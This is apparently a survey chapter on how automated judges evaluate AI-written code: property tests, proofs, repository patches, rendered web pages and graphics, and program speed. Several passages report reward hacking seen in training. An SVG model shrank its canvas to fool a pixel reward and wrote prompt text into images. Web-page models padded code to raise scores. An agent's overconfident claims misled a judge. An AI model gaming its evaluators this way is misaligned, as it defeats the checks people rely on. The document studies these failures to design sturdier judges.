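Most mistakes in property-based tests fall into four groups, which the median function can illustrate:

| Fault | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| The property is too weak | The median lies between the smallest and largest numbers | False acceptance |
| The property is false | The median is one of the numbers in the list | False rejection |
| The property copies the code | The median equals `sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]` | False acceptance |
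| The generator makes illegal inputs | The list is empty, although the task requires at least one number | False rejection |

The false property is especially harmful here because a correct function fails when it returns 2.5 for [1, 3, 2, 5], while the incorrect function that returns the upper middle number always passes.

Models often write properties that hold in most cases but not all. One test in the study by Vikram and colleagues assumed that a graph without cycles has fewer edges than nodes. That is true of undirected graphs, but the test also generated directed graphs, where it can be false.

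*Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues) finds weak properties by having a model write incorrect programs that still satisfy them. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the property "the output is in order", which shows the tester that the property doesn't check whether the output contains the input's elements.

False properties are easier to find when a trusted program is available. *PROGRESS* (2026), which looks for bugs introduced by changes, discards any property that fails on the original version. A judge can't do this with a new candidate, because the failure might be a real bug. Rewriting the property is also risky. *PropGen* (2026), a system for testing mobile apps, corrected 118 of 127 properties that had caused false alarms. In four of the other nine cases, the revised property no longer tested what it was meant to.

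A judge that takes its properties from the candidate code risks copying the candidate's mistakes. A second implementation based on the specification avoids this risk. The agent in Naziri and colleagues' study tested a tool that lists when scheduled jobs are due. It wrote a 92-line model based on the scheduler's manual and found a case in which the tool listed a time on the wrong day.

Maaz and colleagues instruct their agent to leave out some legal inputs if it can't otherwise avoid illegal ones. This reduces false alarms, but it may also exclude the inputs that would reveal a bug.

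### From samples to proofs

Two 32-bit integers have about 18 billion billion possible combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years, but a proof can cover every pair by reasoning about the program instead of running it.

Symbolic execution checks a property by running a program with symbols such as *x* in place of actual values and recording the conditions under which each path through the code runs. A solver then looks for values that meet those conditions and violate the property. Any such values give the judge a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exist on any path, the property holds for every input. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* uses symbolic execution to group candidate programs that behave alike before choosing among them.

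The number of paths can grow quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,024 paths, and a loop adds more each time it repeats. Tools can keep this manageable by limiting the size of the input, but the proof then covers only inputs within that limit. A proof that a function correctly sorts every list of up to eight numbers doesn't rule out a bug that appears with nine.

Other proofs have no size limit but need a detailed argument, which a language model can write. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this is a good use of language models because a small, trusted program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, however many the model writes.

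Proof checking can also provide a training reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that training with such a reward raised a model's success rate from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a benchmark for verified programs. Its reward includes an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier. Some safeguard of this kind is necessary because a proof can be valid even when the specification is too weak. For example, if the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a model can prove that a function returning an empty list is correct.

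## Judging changes to whole repositories

Programmers spend much of their time changing existing projects. The task usually comes as an issue, which is a written bug report or request, and the candidate is a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,983 such tasks from 12 popular Python projects. On average, the project had more than 1,500 files and 300,000 lines of code.

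Suppose the faulty median function is part of an online shop's software. An issue reports that the median of [1, 3, 2, 5] comes out as 3, and a patch corrects it to 2.5. Other code uses the function to find the median order value, then looks up the order with exactly that value. This worked while the function always returned a number from the list, but it crashes with the patch. A judge that tested only the function would accept the patch.

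### From installation to verdict

The judge first installs the project in a sandbox, along with the other software it depends on. It runs the existing tests on the unmodified code to learn which ones already fail. Then it writes a reproduction test, which should fail because of the reported problem and pass once someone has fixed it. After applying the patch, the judge runs the new test and the existing tests, and compares the results with those from before:

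| Test | Before the patch | After the patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | fails | passes | The patch fixes the reported problem |
| New | fails | fails | The patch doesn't work, or the test is wrong |
| New | passes | passes | The test doesn't reproduce the problem |
| Existing | passes | fails | The patch broke something, or the test required the old bug |
| Existing | fails | fails | The test gives no evidence about the patch |

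An existing test that starts to fail doesn't always count against the patch. The shop's tests might wrongly require a median of 3 for [1, 3, 2, 5], so a correct patch would fail them. In SWT-Bench, the developers' own fixes caused an average of 1.5 existing tests per task to fail, out of about 123. Another five tests failed both with and without the fix, so a judge that skipped the run on unmodified code might attribute those failures to the patch.

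The judge also reads the patch, since a bad change can pass the tests. For example, a patch might return 2.5 only for the exact list in the issue. The judge can then give its verdict, or report that it couldn't reach one because the project wouldn't run. It must compute the verdict somewhere the candidate can't modify. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding the hidden tests to the environment only at grading.

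### Building the environment

Large projects are hard to install because their instructions are often incomplete and their packages may work only in certain versions. Like a programmer, an agent can follow the instructions, read the errors and try again. ExecutionAgent, the system in *You Name It, I Run It* (2024), needed an average of 74 minutes and $0.16 in model costs per project. According to *Environment-in-the-Loop* (2026), it correctly set up 33 of 50 projects in five programming languages. Its counts of passed, failed and skipped tests differed from a manual check by an average of 7.5%. If a few tests are missing, a judge can still compare results before and after a patch, but it won't detect damage that only those tests would reveal.

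*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to prepare training tasks from a large collection of Python projects. The model read files such as the README, wrote up to three installation recipes per task, and revised any that caused errors. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects. An interactive agent sometimes did better but used far more computation.

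Other systems have much higher reported rates. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports that Repo2Run, which undoes setup steps that fail, built 86.0% of its environments, compared with 6.0% for pipreqs, a tool that works out a project's dependencies without running it. *SetupX* (2026) reports a pass rate of up to 92% for an agent that reuses fixes from other projects and saves snapshots so that it can return to a working state. *RAT* (2026) reports that its agent outperformed human experts on a benchmark with more than 2,500 projects.

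These success rates don't show which system is best, because the projects and the definitions of success differ. Ye (2026), in *HerAgent*, points out that evaluations often count a setup as successful once the dependencies install or some of the tests run, even though the project may still not work. Ye proposes three levels of success, the highest of which requires the project's main program to run. A judge also needs the tests for the patched code to run, and they may not run even if the main program does.

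An agent may also spend many minutes on an installation that fails. *Speculative Forking* (2026) tries several setup routes in parallel and keeps the first that works. On 334 tasks in nine languages, this raised the success rate by 6.4 to 12.0 percentage points over the best earlier method and cut average setup time by 22.4% to 41.6%.

After a successful installation, the judge still needs what *RepoLaunch* (2026) calls repository management: a command that rebuilds the project after a change, a command that runs the tests, and a program that turns their output into a list of passes and failures. If the judge doesn't rebuild a C++ project, for instance, it will test the old code and the patch will appear to have no effect.

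Trial and error can also leave behind files that make the project work by accident. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) checks for this by replaying the finished build script in a fresh environment. CodeMidas runs each task's tests in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two containers with the incomplete code and pass in the four with the reference solution. Badertdinov and colleagues also record the exact version of every package, because later releases can change the results.

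Some environments remain unreliable despite such checks. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of their original 2,294 tasks because the official tests didn't pass reliably even with the official fix. The causes included flaky tests, faulty setups and tests that timed out.

### Tests that reproduce the issue

In 2024, the best system that Mündler and colleagues tried reproduced only 18.5% of the issues in a smaller version of SWT-Bench. An issue counted as reproduced if at least one new test failed on the old code and passed with the official fix, and no new test failed with the fix. The system was SWE-agent, a coding agent, using GPT-4 and explicitly instructed to run its tests before submitting them. Without that instruction, it reproduced 15.9%.

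Success rates have since risen sharply. *DPIAgent* (2026) reports 81.8% with GPT-5 on the 433 tasks of SWT-Bench Verified. Its agent first explores the code and must write down the bug's location and cause, the expected behaviour and a plan for the test. It then loses its search tools and gets tools for editing and running tests. Splitting the job this way raised the success rate by 14.2 points with GPT-5 mini but only 2.1 points with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

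The system can also choose among several tests. It rewrites the issue in five ways, produces six candidate tests, and has another agent write three possible fixes. It then chooses the test that fails on the old code and passes with the most fixes, which raised the success rate to 86.2%. A judge comparing several patches already has such a set of fixes, although the patches may share a mistake.

The results are lower in other programming languages. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, tested agents on 340 tasks in eight languages, with 40 to 45 tasks per language. These are the percentages of issues that two of the agents reproduced:

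| Language | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 82.5 | 67.5 |
| Rust | 71.1 | 57.8 |
| C | 70.0 | 55.0 |
| TypeScript | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| JavaScript | 66.7 | 57.8 |
| Go | 62.2 | 44.4 |
| C++ | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Java | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| All | 65.3 | 56.5 |

The C++ projects are also the largest in the collection, so the language may not be the only reason for the low scores.

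A judge can check that its test fails on the old code, but without the official fix it can't check that the test passes on correct code. With Claude Opus 5, 89.1% of tasks had at least one new test that failed on the old code, but only 65.3% met the full standard, because in the other 23.8% at least one new test failed even with the official fix. A judge that required every new test to pass would therefore have rejected the correct patch in about a quarter of the tasks where it seemed to have reproduced the problem.

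The reason for a failure also matters, because a test that can't find a package fails before the patch just as a good reproduction test would. Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, examined 994 tests by two systems and found that 435 didn't work. Errors in the test environment affected 12.1% of all the tests, incorrect use of software libraries 10.2%, and assertions that checked the wrong thing 5.8%. Only 1.9% failed because the model had misunderstood the requirements. The models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and stronger models should make fewer of the simpler mistakes.

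One of the two systems, AssertFlip, avoids many of these errors by first writing a test that passes on the buggy code, then reversing the assertion. For the median issue, it would write a test that expects 3, confirm that it passes, and then change the test so that 3 counts as a failure. Because the first version ran successfully, the later failure is unlikely to come from a missing package. With GPT-5 mini, 17.1% of AssertFlip's tests failed to reproduce the issue, compared with 39.2% for OpenHands, a general coding agent. But OpenHands wrote more tests, and 282 of them worked, compared with 218 of AssertFlip's.

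Even unreliable reproduction tests can help select patches. Mündler and colleagues used SWE-agent to write both patches and tests, and kept only patches that passed all of their new tests. This more than doubled the share of correct patches, to 47.8% of those kept. However, the filter kept only 20% of all the correct patches.

The same agent wrote working tests for 44 of the 276 issues and correct patches for 50, but did both for only seven. About eight would overlap by chance, so fixing an issue correctly didn't predict writing a working test for it.

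### R2E-Gym: combining tests with reading

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared an executing judge with a reading judge on SWE-bench Verified. They trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks with one attempt each. They then gave each judge 26 patches per task to choose from. At least one patch was correct for 64.4% of the tasks, so a perfect judge would have reached that score.

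The executing judge uses a testing agent trained to explore the project and write a script of ten tests. The judge discards any patch that passes fewer existing tests than the best candidate, then counts how many new tests each remaining patch passes. Comparing patches with one another keeps the judge from rejecting all of them when an existing test requires the old bug.

The reading judge is a 14-billion-parameter model that sees the issue, the patch and a full record of the coding agent's work. It predicts YES or NO, and its score is

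$$s = \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES}) + P(\text{NO})}$$

The record includes the output of any commands the coding agent ran, so this judge can see test results without running any tests itself.

Both judges improved as the number of patches grew, but soon levelled off. The executing judge reached 43.7% and the reading judge 42.8%. They had different weaknesses, so the researchers combined them. The combined judge keeps the patches with the highest reading scores, then adds each patch's reading score to the number of new tests it passes. For example, three patches might score as follows:

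| Patch | Existing tests passed | New tests passed | Reading score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 120 | 7 of 10 | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| B | 120 of 120 | 7 of 10 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| C | 119 of 120 | 10 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Patch C gets no credit for its new tests because it broke an existing one. A and B tie on tests, so the reading score decides between them. Since the reading score is at most 1, it can't outweigh a lead of two tests. The combined judge picked a correct patch for 51.0% of the tasks.

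Ties between patches caused much of the executing judge's difficulty. For most tasks, fewer than 20% of its tests separated the highest-ranked correct patches from the highest-ranked wrong ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many others failed even with the official fix, mainly because they contained errors.

Some tests pass a wrong patch and fail a correct one. Jain and colleagues call these tests toxic. They were rare overall but made up as many as 10% of the tests for a small share of the tasks. Toxic tests matter most when few tests separate the patches. If only two of ten tests do so, one good and one toxic, they cancel out. If the only test that separates them is toxic, the wrong patch wins. The first step of the combined judge gives some protection, because a wrong patch with a low reading score never reaches the tests. Without that step, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.8%.

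The coding agent's optimistic statements sometimes misled the reading judge. For one wrong patch, the judge gave the most weight to passages in which the agent stated that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked. But the record also helped. A judge that saw the full record picked correctly for 42.8% of the tasks, compared with 37.6% for one trained on patches alone.

Existing tests accounted for more than half of the gain from combining the judges. Adding only those tests to the reading judge raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 47.4%, and the rest of the gain came from the new tests. Writing more tests could be a better use of computation than writing more patches. With 16 patches per task, the combined judge scored 47.6%. Five more patches raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3%.

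### Scoring patches without running tests

A stronger reading judge may not need tests to choose well. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score the full record of an agent's work, using far more data than was used to train the reading judge in R2E-Gym. When the model chose among 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified, the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder-Flash rose from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the model's scores as rewards solved 3 percentage points more tasks than one trained with rewards from tests.

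The researchers, like CodeScaler's developers, attribute this advantage to scores finer than pass or fail. But better selection didn't guarantee stable training. Two early versions of the judge improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, yet one supported steady learning and the other caused training to collapse.

Training uses the scores of all attempts at a task, whereas selection uses only the highest, so the researchers also measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The version that supported steady learning had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other. It was also about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the true chance of success. If a judge scores attempts at 0.9 when only 60% of them are correct, training will reward many mistakes.

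Like CodeScaler, SWE-RM was trained on labels based on test results and does not produce a failing test that can be rerun. Errors in the tests can make the labels wrong, and *UTBoost* (2025) found 345 wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, replaced tests with a checklist. An agent explores the project before seeing any patch, much as Veritas writes its verifiers in advance, and lists 13 to 26 criteria. They cover the scope of the change, the requirements in the issue, shortcuts such as weakening tests, and likely problems when the code runs. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. A language model then reads each patch and sets $s_i$ to 1 if the patch meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

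$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A short rubric for the median issue might require the right answer for lists of even length (weight 3), working code wherever the project uses the median (weight 2), and no unrelated changes (weight 1). The patch that breaks the order lookup meets the first and last criteria, so it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Exploring the project is essential here because the issue doesn't mention the order lookup.

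The researchers compared several judges on 16 patches per task from each of two models. The table shows how often each method picked a correct patch:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Picking the patch most like the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Running tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Comparing with a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
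| Reading the patch without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Scoring with a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The comparison probably understates what an executing judge can do. The judge's score came only from the new tests, whereas R2E-Gym got much of its improvement from the project's existing tests. The comparison also didn't include a judge that combined rubrics with tests.

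Rubrics, like tests, can be too strict. GPT-5 classified the criteria failed by patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7. It considered 54% of these failures useful, often because the patch missed the underlying cause or an unusual case, and 46% unhelpful, for example because the criterion was redundant or required one particular fix. Even the developers' own patches sometimes lost points for changing a different part of the project than the rubric specified.

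Judges have less room to improve results when the coding models are better. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches per task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. It chose a correct patch for 78.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 76.8% for always using Claude's patch and 84.4% for choosing a correct patch whenever there was one.

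### Judges that explore the project

An agent that writes a rubric explores the project once, and then another model scores the patch without seeing anything else. Other judges explore the finished work. Agent-as-a-Judge, a 2024 system by Zhuge and colleagues, checks a project against a list of requirements. It finds and reads the relevant files before deciding whether the project meets each requirement. This suits tasks that ask for a whole program, because a single pass or fail wouldn't show which parts work.

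CodeVisionary, a 2025 system by Wang and colleagues, gathers evidence by running the code and using other tools, then has several model judges discuss the score. A judge that gathers evidence this way can choose its next check based on what it has just found. In the shop example, it could search for every use of the median function, find the order lookup and run it. It could also miss the lookup, or stop after finding evidence that the main function works.

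R2E-Gym offers some evidence that exploration helps an agent write better tests. Its testing agent could examine the project and run its tests while writing them. When Jain and colleagues replaced that agent's tests with ones from Agentless, a system that writes them without exploring, the combined judge's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.8%. The testing agent had also been specially trained, so exploration may explain only part of the difference.

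## Judging web pages and graphics by rendering them

A request for a to-do list web page has no single expected output for a unit test to check. One model may build a table and another a column of cards, with different names for the buttons and functions, and both pages can be right. Code can also run without errors and still draw white text on a white background, a chart with overlapping labels, or a game character that slides without moving its legs.

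A judge can find such faults by rendering the code, which means producing the picture a user would see. For a web page, a program such as Playwright opens the code in a browser, takes screenshots, and sends clicks and key presses. An SVG image is a text file of instructions for drawing circles, curves and other shapes, and a renderer turns those instructions into pixels.

Suppose a to-do page looks exactly as the user asked, with a delete button beside each task. The buttons run this JavaScript:

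```js
function deleteTask(id) {
  tasks.filter(task => task.id !== id);
  drawList();
}
```

The `filter` command makes a new list without the deleted task but leaves the old list, `tasks`, unchanged. The function never stores the new list, so the page redraws the old one. The button seems to do nothing, and the browser reports no error. The second line should begin with `tasks =`.

### Comparing a screenshot with a target image

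If the user supplies a picture of the intended result, the judge can compare it with a screenshot pixel by pixel. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, use this measure for SVG images:

$$R = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_k - y_k)^2,\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the values of pixel *k* in the two images, after each image is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 to remove overall differences in brightness and contrast. "Clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. Before clipping, the formula equals 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the images, so identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score −1.

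The measure heavily penalizes small shifts in thin lines. For example, the target might be a white image 100 pixels wide with a vertical black line one pixel wide. If the model draws the line one pixel too far to the right, the correlation is about −0.01 and the score is −1, the same as for an unrelated picture. Rodriguez and colleagues saw a similar effect on icons made of thin strokes. Training raised their larger model's perceived-similarity score from 85.2 to 90.0, but its pixel error also rose, from 6.16 to 7.38.

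The measure also can't detect anything that doesn't change how the page looks. The to-do page can score a perfect 1 with a broken delete button, because the button looks the same as a working one. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) points out this limitation in Design2Code and Web2Code, two benchmarks in which models recreate a page from a screenshot.

A screenshot also shows only one window size and one set of content. *RefCraft* (2026) measures each page at three widths, from 1280 down to 390 pixels. It fills lists with zero or 300 rows and inserts an 80-character string without spaces. These checks could reveal that long task names run off the screen, but they wouldn't expose the broken button.

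### Scoring screenshots against a checklist

Most people who ask for a web page have no target image to compare it with. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can instead judge a screenshot of the page against a list of requirements.

*ArtifactsBench* (2025), from Tencent, uses this method for 1,825 tasks, including web pages, SVG images, games and simulations. Each task has a ten-item checklist that a language model drafted and people refined. Five items cover appearance and interaction, and the other five cover the code. The judge receives the task, the model's answer and screenshots, and scores each item on a ten-point scale.

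To check the judge, front-end engineers scored six models' answers to 280 of the tasks without seeing its scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro put 91.0% of the pairs of answers in the same order as the engineers.

Other evidence suggests that individual verdicts can be much less reliable than rankings of models. *The Verification Horizon* tested judges that used screenshots, code and an average of 26 checklist items per task. The judges ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. A judge that is poor at choosing between two pages can still rank models well, because errors that don't favour any one model largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks.

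A checklist item for the to-do page might be "users can delete tasks". The screenshot shows a delete button and the code has a function called `deleteTask`, so the judge may well give full marks unless it detects the missing `tasks =`.

### Screenshots over time

One screenshot can't show whether a loading symbol is spinning, so ArtifactsBench takes one before, one during and one after a scripted interaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers on 87.1% of pairs when given one screenshot and 91.0% when given three.

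The three screenshots show the to-do page's fault only if the script clicks a delete button, in which case the task is still there in the last one. If the script adds a task instead, the page appears to work. *ArtifactsBench* acknowledges that a few snapshots may also miss problems in long sequences of actions or in the physics of a game.

A judge can choose the actions to suit the page. In the system described in *The Verification Horizon*, a model receives the requirements and a description of the page's structure, then plans all the clicks and key presses at once. A browser carries them out and records the screen, and another model judges frames from the recording along with the code. Planning everything in one step takes little compute, but the model can't adjust the plan if the page does something unexpected. If a delete button opens an "Are you sure?" window, for example, the remaining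 clicks may miss their targets.

Games pose a further problem because they keep running while a model decides what to do. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) pauses the game between actions and usually advances its clock by half a second per action, so a model doesn't lose just because it is slow.

### An agent that clicks through the page

A web agent takes one action at a time and looks at the resulting page before choosing the next. To test the to-do page, it could add a task called "Buy milk", click the delete button beside it, and check whether the task disappears, which would immediately reveal the fault.

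*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests websites this way. It has 101 requests for websites and 647 tests, each of which gives an action and its expected result. GPT-4o drafted the tests and two doctoral students corrected them. A web agent carries out each test and answers YES, PARTIAL or NO. The researchers estimate that running the full set once with human testers would take about 11 hours and cost about $378.

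The results show that attractive pages often don't work. Websites by Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 52.0% of the visual design tests but only 17.1% of the functional tests. That model is old, but 2026 benchmarks still find the same gap. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) reports that models reliably produced scientific web applications that compiled and looked complete, but struggled to make them respond properly. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) found a similar gap on its WebIGBench benchmark, which covers 871 actions on 103 pages. *Vision2Web* (2026) therefore checks function and appearance separately, using a web agent that follows expert-designed workflows to test function.

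When people repeated the WebGen-Bench tests on websites from three models, they agreed with the agent on 86.1% to 94.4% of the tests. The websites failed most of the tests, which makes agreement easier. An agent that always answered NO would have agreed with people at least 58% of the time. The agent's agreement with people was highest on the websites that failed most often and lowest on those that failed least often.

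In *EvoWeb* (2026), engineers checked 300 of the browser agent's verdicts using its screenshots and a record of its actions. The screenshots were enough for 261 verdicts, and the engineers agreed with 95.0% of those. They had to inspect the live page for the other 39, and agreed with only 38.5%. An agent's verdict is therefore much easier to trust if its screenshots show the result of the action.

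### Agents that fail the test themselves

An agent may fail to delete a task because the button doesn't work, or because it clicked in the wrong place. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *WebDevJudge*, measured how often this matters. They built 502 tests of individual features and compared an agent, UI-TARS-1.5, with a model that only read the code. Both were right 75.1% of the time, but they made different mistakes. The published precision and recall imply these rates:

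| Judge | Working features accepted | Broken features accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 90% | 44% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 70% | 19% |

The code reader often found relevant code and wrongly assumed that it worked, as it might with `deleteTask`. The agent sometimes got lost or misread the screen, then reported a working feature as broken. If a page had five working features and the agent's errors were independent, the agent would accept all five only about 17% of the time.

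Combining the two judges, so that a feature passed if either accepted it, raised agreement with human experts on whole pages by just over one percentage point. But this rule would accept the broken delete button whenever the code reader missed the fault, even if the agent had clicked the button and seen that nothing happened.

Both kinds of judge can also take a requirement too literally. In one case, a page had to let users rate a "Demonstration" but labelled the rating "Presentation". The instructions allowed different wording and people accepted the page, but the code reader and the agent both rejected it.

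The main WebDevJudge benchmark contains 654 pairs of web pages labelled by experts. For each pair, the judge must decide which page is better or declare a tie. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 70.3% of the pairs when it compared the pages directly, while people agreed on 84.6%. The agent agreed with the experts on 60.6%, but it had to score each page separately against a list of yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 agreed on 65.0% when it scored pages this way.

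Newer agents are less likely to reject working features. Chi and colleagues tested judges on 412 requirements for games, most of them based on users' complaints. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right verdict:

| What the judge could do | Working requirements | Broken requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the code | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Inspect the code and play the game | 92.1% | 71.1% |

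Playing the game helped mainly with broken requirements, but the judge still missed 29% of them. It could also answer "unverifiable" rather than call a feature broken when it couldn't complete the test. WebIGBench instead includes only pages on which a reference agent could complete every action.

### Code, images or both

Several studies compared what judges could do with code, images or both. The table gives their agreement with human experts when choosing between two answers:

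| Judge | Benchmark | Images only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | WebDevJudge | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | WebDevJudge | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebDevJudge | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ArtifactsBench | 74.9% | 79.1% | 91.0% |

Code was more useful than images in every case, and using both worked best. Adding images to the code raised agreement by about 12 points on ArtifactsBench but by less than 3 on WebDevJudge. A likely reason is that WebDevJudge shows only the page as it first loads, while ArtifactsBench shows three stages of an interaction.

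Chi and colleagues added a record of up to 30 actions on each page. They used 6,858 pairs of web applications that real users had voted on. Gemini 3 Flash picked the users' choice 65.6% of the time from the code, 67.6% with a screenshot as well, and 69.1% with the record of actions. An agent that chose its actions one by one gave the best results, though even random actions helped. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with any of the visual evidence.

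Scores around 70% look low partly because people disagree about which page is better. Li and colleagues found that two experts who compared 100 pairs without written criteria agreed on only 65.0% of them. Agreement was 92.0% on a smaller set with detailed yes-or-no criteria.

### Rendering as a training reward

Models usually learn to write SVG code by predicting the next piece of an existing file, without feedback on the images their own code produces. Rodriguez and colleagues added a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning. For each target image, the model writes 64 SVG files and a renderer draws them. A file's reward is higher when its drawing matches the target's pixels and overall content, and when its code is short.

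This stage cut the 7-billion-parameter model's pixel error on complex images from 8.60 to 4.01. It also shortened the model's files, which went from about 2,800 tokens longer than the originals on average to about 250 tokens longer.

The model also found ways to raise its reward without drawing better. It set its drawing size to one unit by one unit, which made the renderer produce a tiny image. The system shrank the target to match, so little detail remained to compare. The researchers stopped this by always rendering at the target's original size.

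The reward for short code caused another failure, in which files kept shrinking until they were unusable. Giving that reward less weight early in training solved this. When drawing from a text description, the model sometimes wrote the description in the picture, which raised its score for how well the image matched the words. The researchers then removed such text before rendering.

In *The Verification Horizon*, models trained to write web pages learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code when the judge saw only the code and static screenshots. Training with a judge that also saw recorded interactions kept the code length stable and led to better test scores. Using this judge to select the best of four attempts as training examples also raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

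Chi and colleagues went further and trained a reward model given only the recorded interactions, not the code. To save money, they used random actions, so they left out games, which are rarely played well with random actions. Compared with a reward model given only code, this model led to 35.7% less code and raised the share of pages that built successfully from 81.3% to 88.5%.

Appearance and function can also be separate parts of the reward. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) uses both screenshot scores and the results of an agent's tests to reward each step of building a website. Adding the two scores together can give a beautiful to-do page with a broken delete button the same reward as a plain one that works. *WebGen-R1* (2026) reports appearance separately from the share of websites that pass functional checks, such as button clicks and form submissions.

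Interaction can also guide repairs without any training. In another experiment by Chi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna had five attempts to repair broken games. It fixed 75.5% of the faulty requirements when it could play each new version and 55.4% when it could only inspect the code. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol judged which repairs had worked, so both figures include its mistakes.

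## Judging speed, memory use and security

A functional test checks a program's output for a chosen input. It usually doesn't measure running time or memory use, or check how the program would respond to an attacker. A program can therefore pass every functional test and still freeze on a large database or let a stranger read private files. To find these faults, a judge has to try different inputs or measure something other than the output.

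### Inputs that separate fast programs from slow ones

Suppose two candidates check whether a list contains a repeated number:

```python
def compare_pairs(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        for j in range(i):
            if xs[i] == xs[j]:
                return True
    return False

def remember(xs):
    seen = set()
    for x in xs:
        if x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
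    return False
```

If a list of *n* numbers has no repeats, the first program makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so its work grows with the square of the list's length. The second looks up each number once, so its work grows in proportion to the length. Suppose a comparison takes 50 nanoseconds, a look-up takes 100, and Python needs 20 milliseconds to start:

| Numbers in the list | `compare_pairs` | `remember` |
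|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.002 ms | 20.001 ms |
| 1,000 | 45 ms | 20.1 ms |
| 100,000 | 250 seconds | 30 ms |

On ten numbers, the two programs take about the same time because nearly all of it goes into starting Python. To compare their speed, the judge needs a long list without repeats, because both programs stop at once if the first two numbers are equal, however long the list is.

EvalPerf, a benchmark from *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024), was an early attempt to supply such inputs. It has 121 problems that demand enough computation to show differences in speed. In *PerfArena* (2026), Rua, Mersha and colleagues started with 1,973 problems from the programming site LeetCode and kept the 99 with the largest ratio between the running times of slow and fast user submissions. They also used ten heavier programs, and chose input sizes that made C++ run for about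 a second but let Python finish its repeated runs within 20 minutes.

### Turning a running time into a score

Running time depends on the computer, so benchmarks compare the candidate's time with that of a reference solution on the same machine. If the reference takes two seconds and the candidate takes five, the candidate runs at 40% of the reference's speed.

EvalPerf uses several reference solutions of different speeds. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) explains that a score of 79.9 means a model's correct programs match the efficiency of 79.9% of the model-written samples. *LLM4EFFI* (2025) describes two alternatives. The Mercury benchmark scores a program by its rank among the running times for the task. ENAMEL takes the worst time at each of several difficulty levels and averages the results. A program that beats an expert's scores above 1.

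Running times also vary between runs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites an experiment in which times varied by 12% but the number of processor instructions varied by only 0.03%. EvalPerf therefore counts instructions. The count is an imperfect substitute for time, because some instructions spend much longer than others waiting for memory. Kadam tested techniques for making code more efficient, and they shortened the running time without reducing the instruction count in about half the cases.

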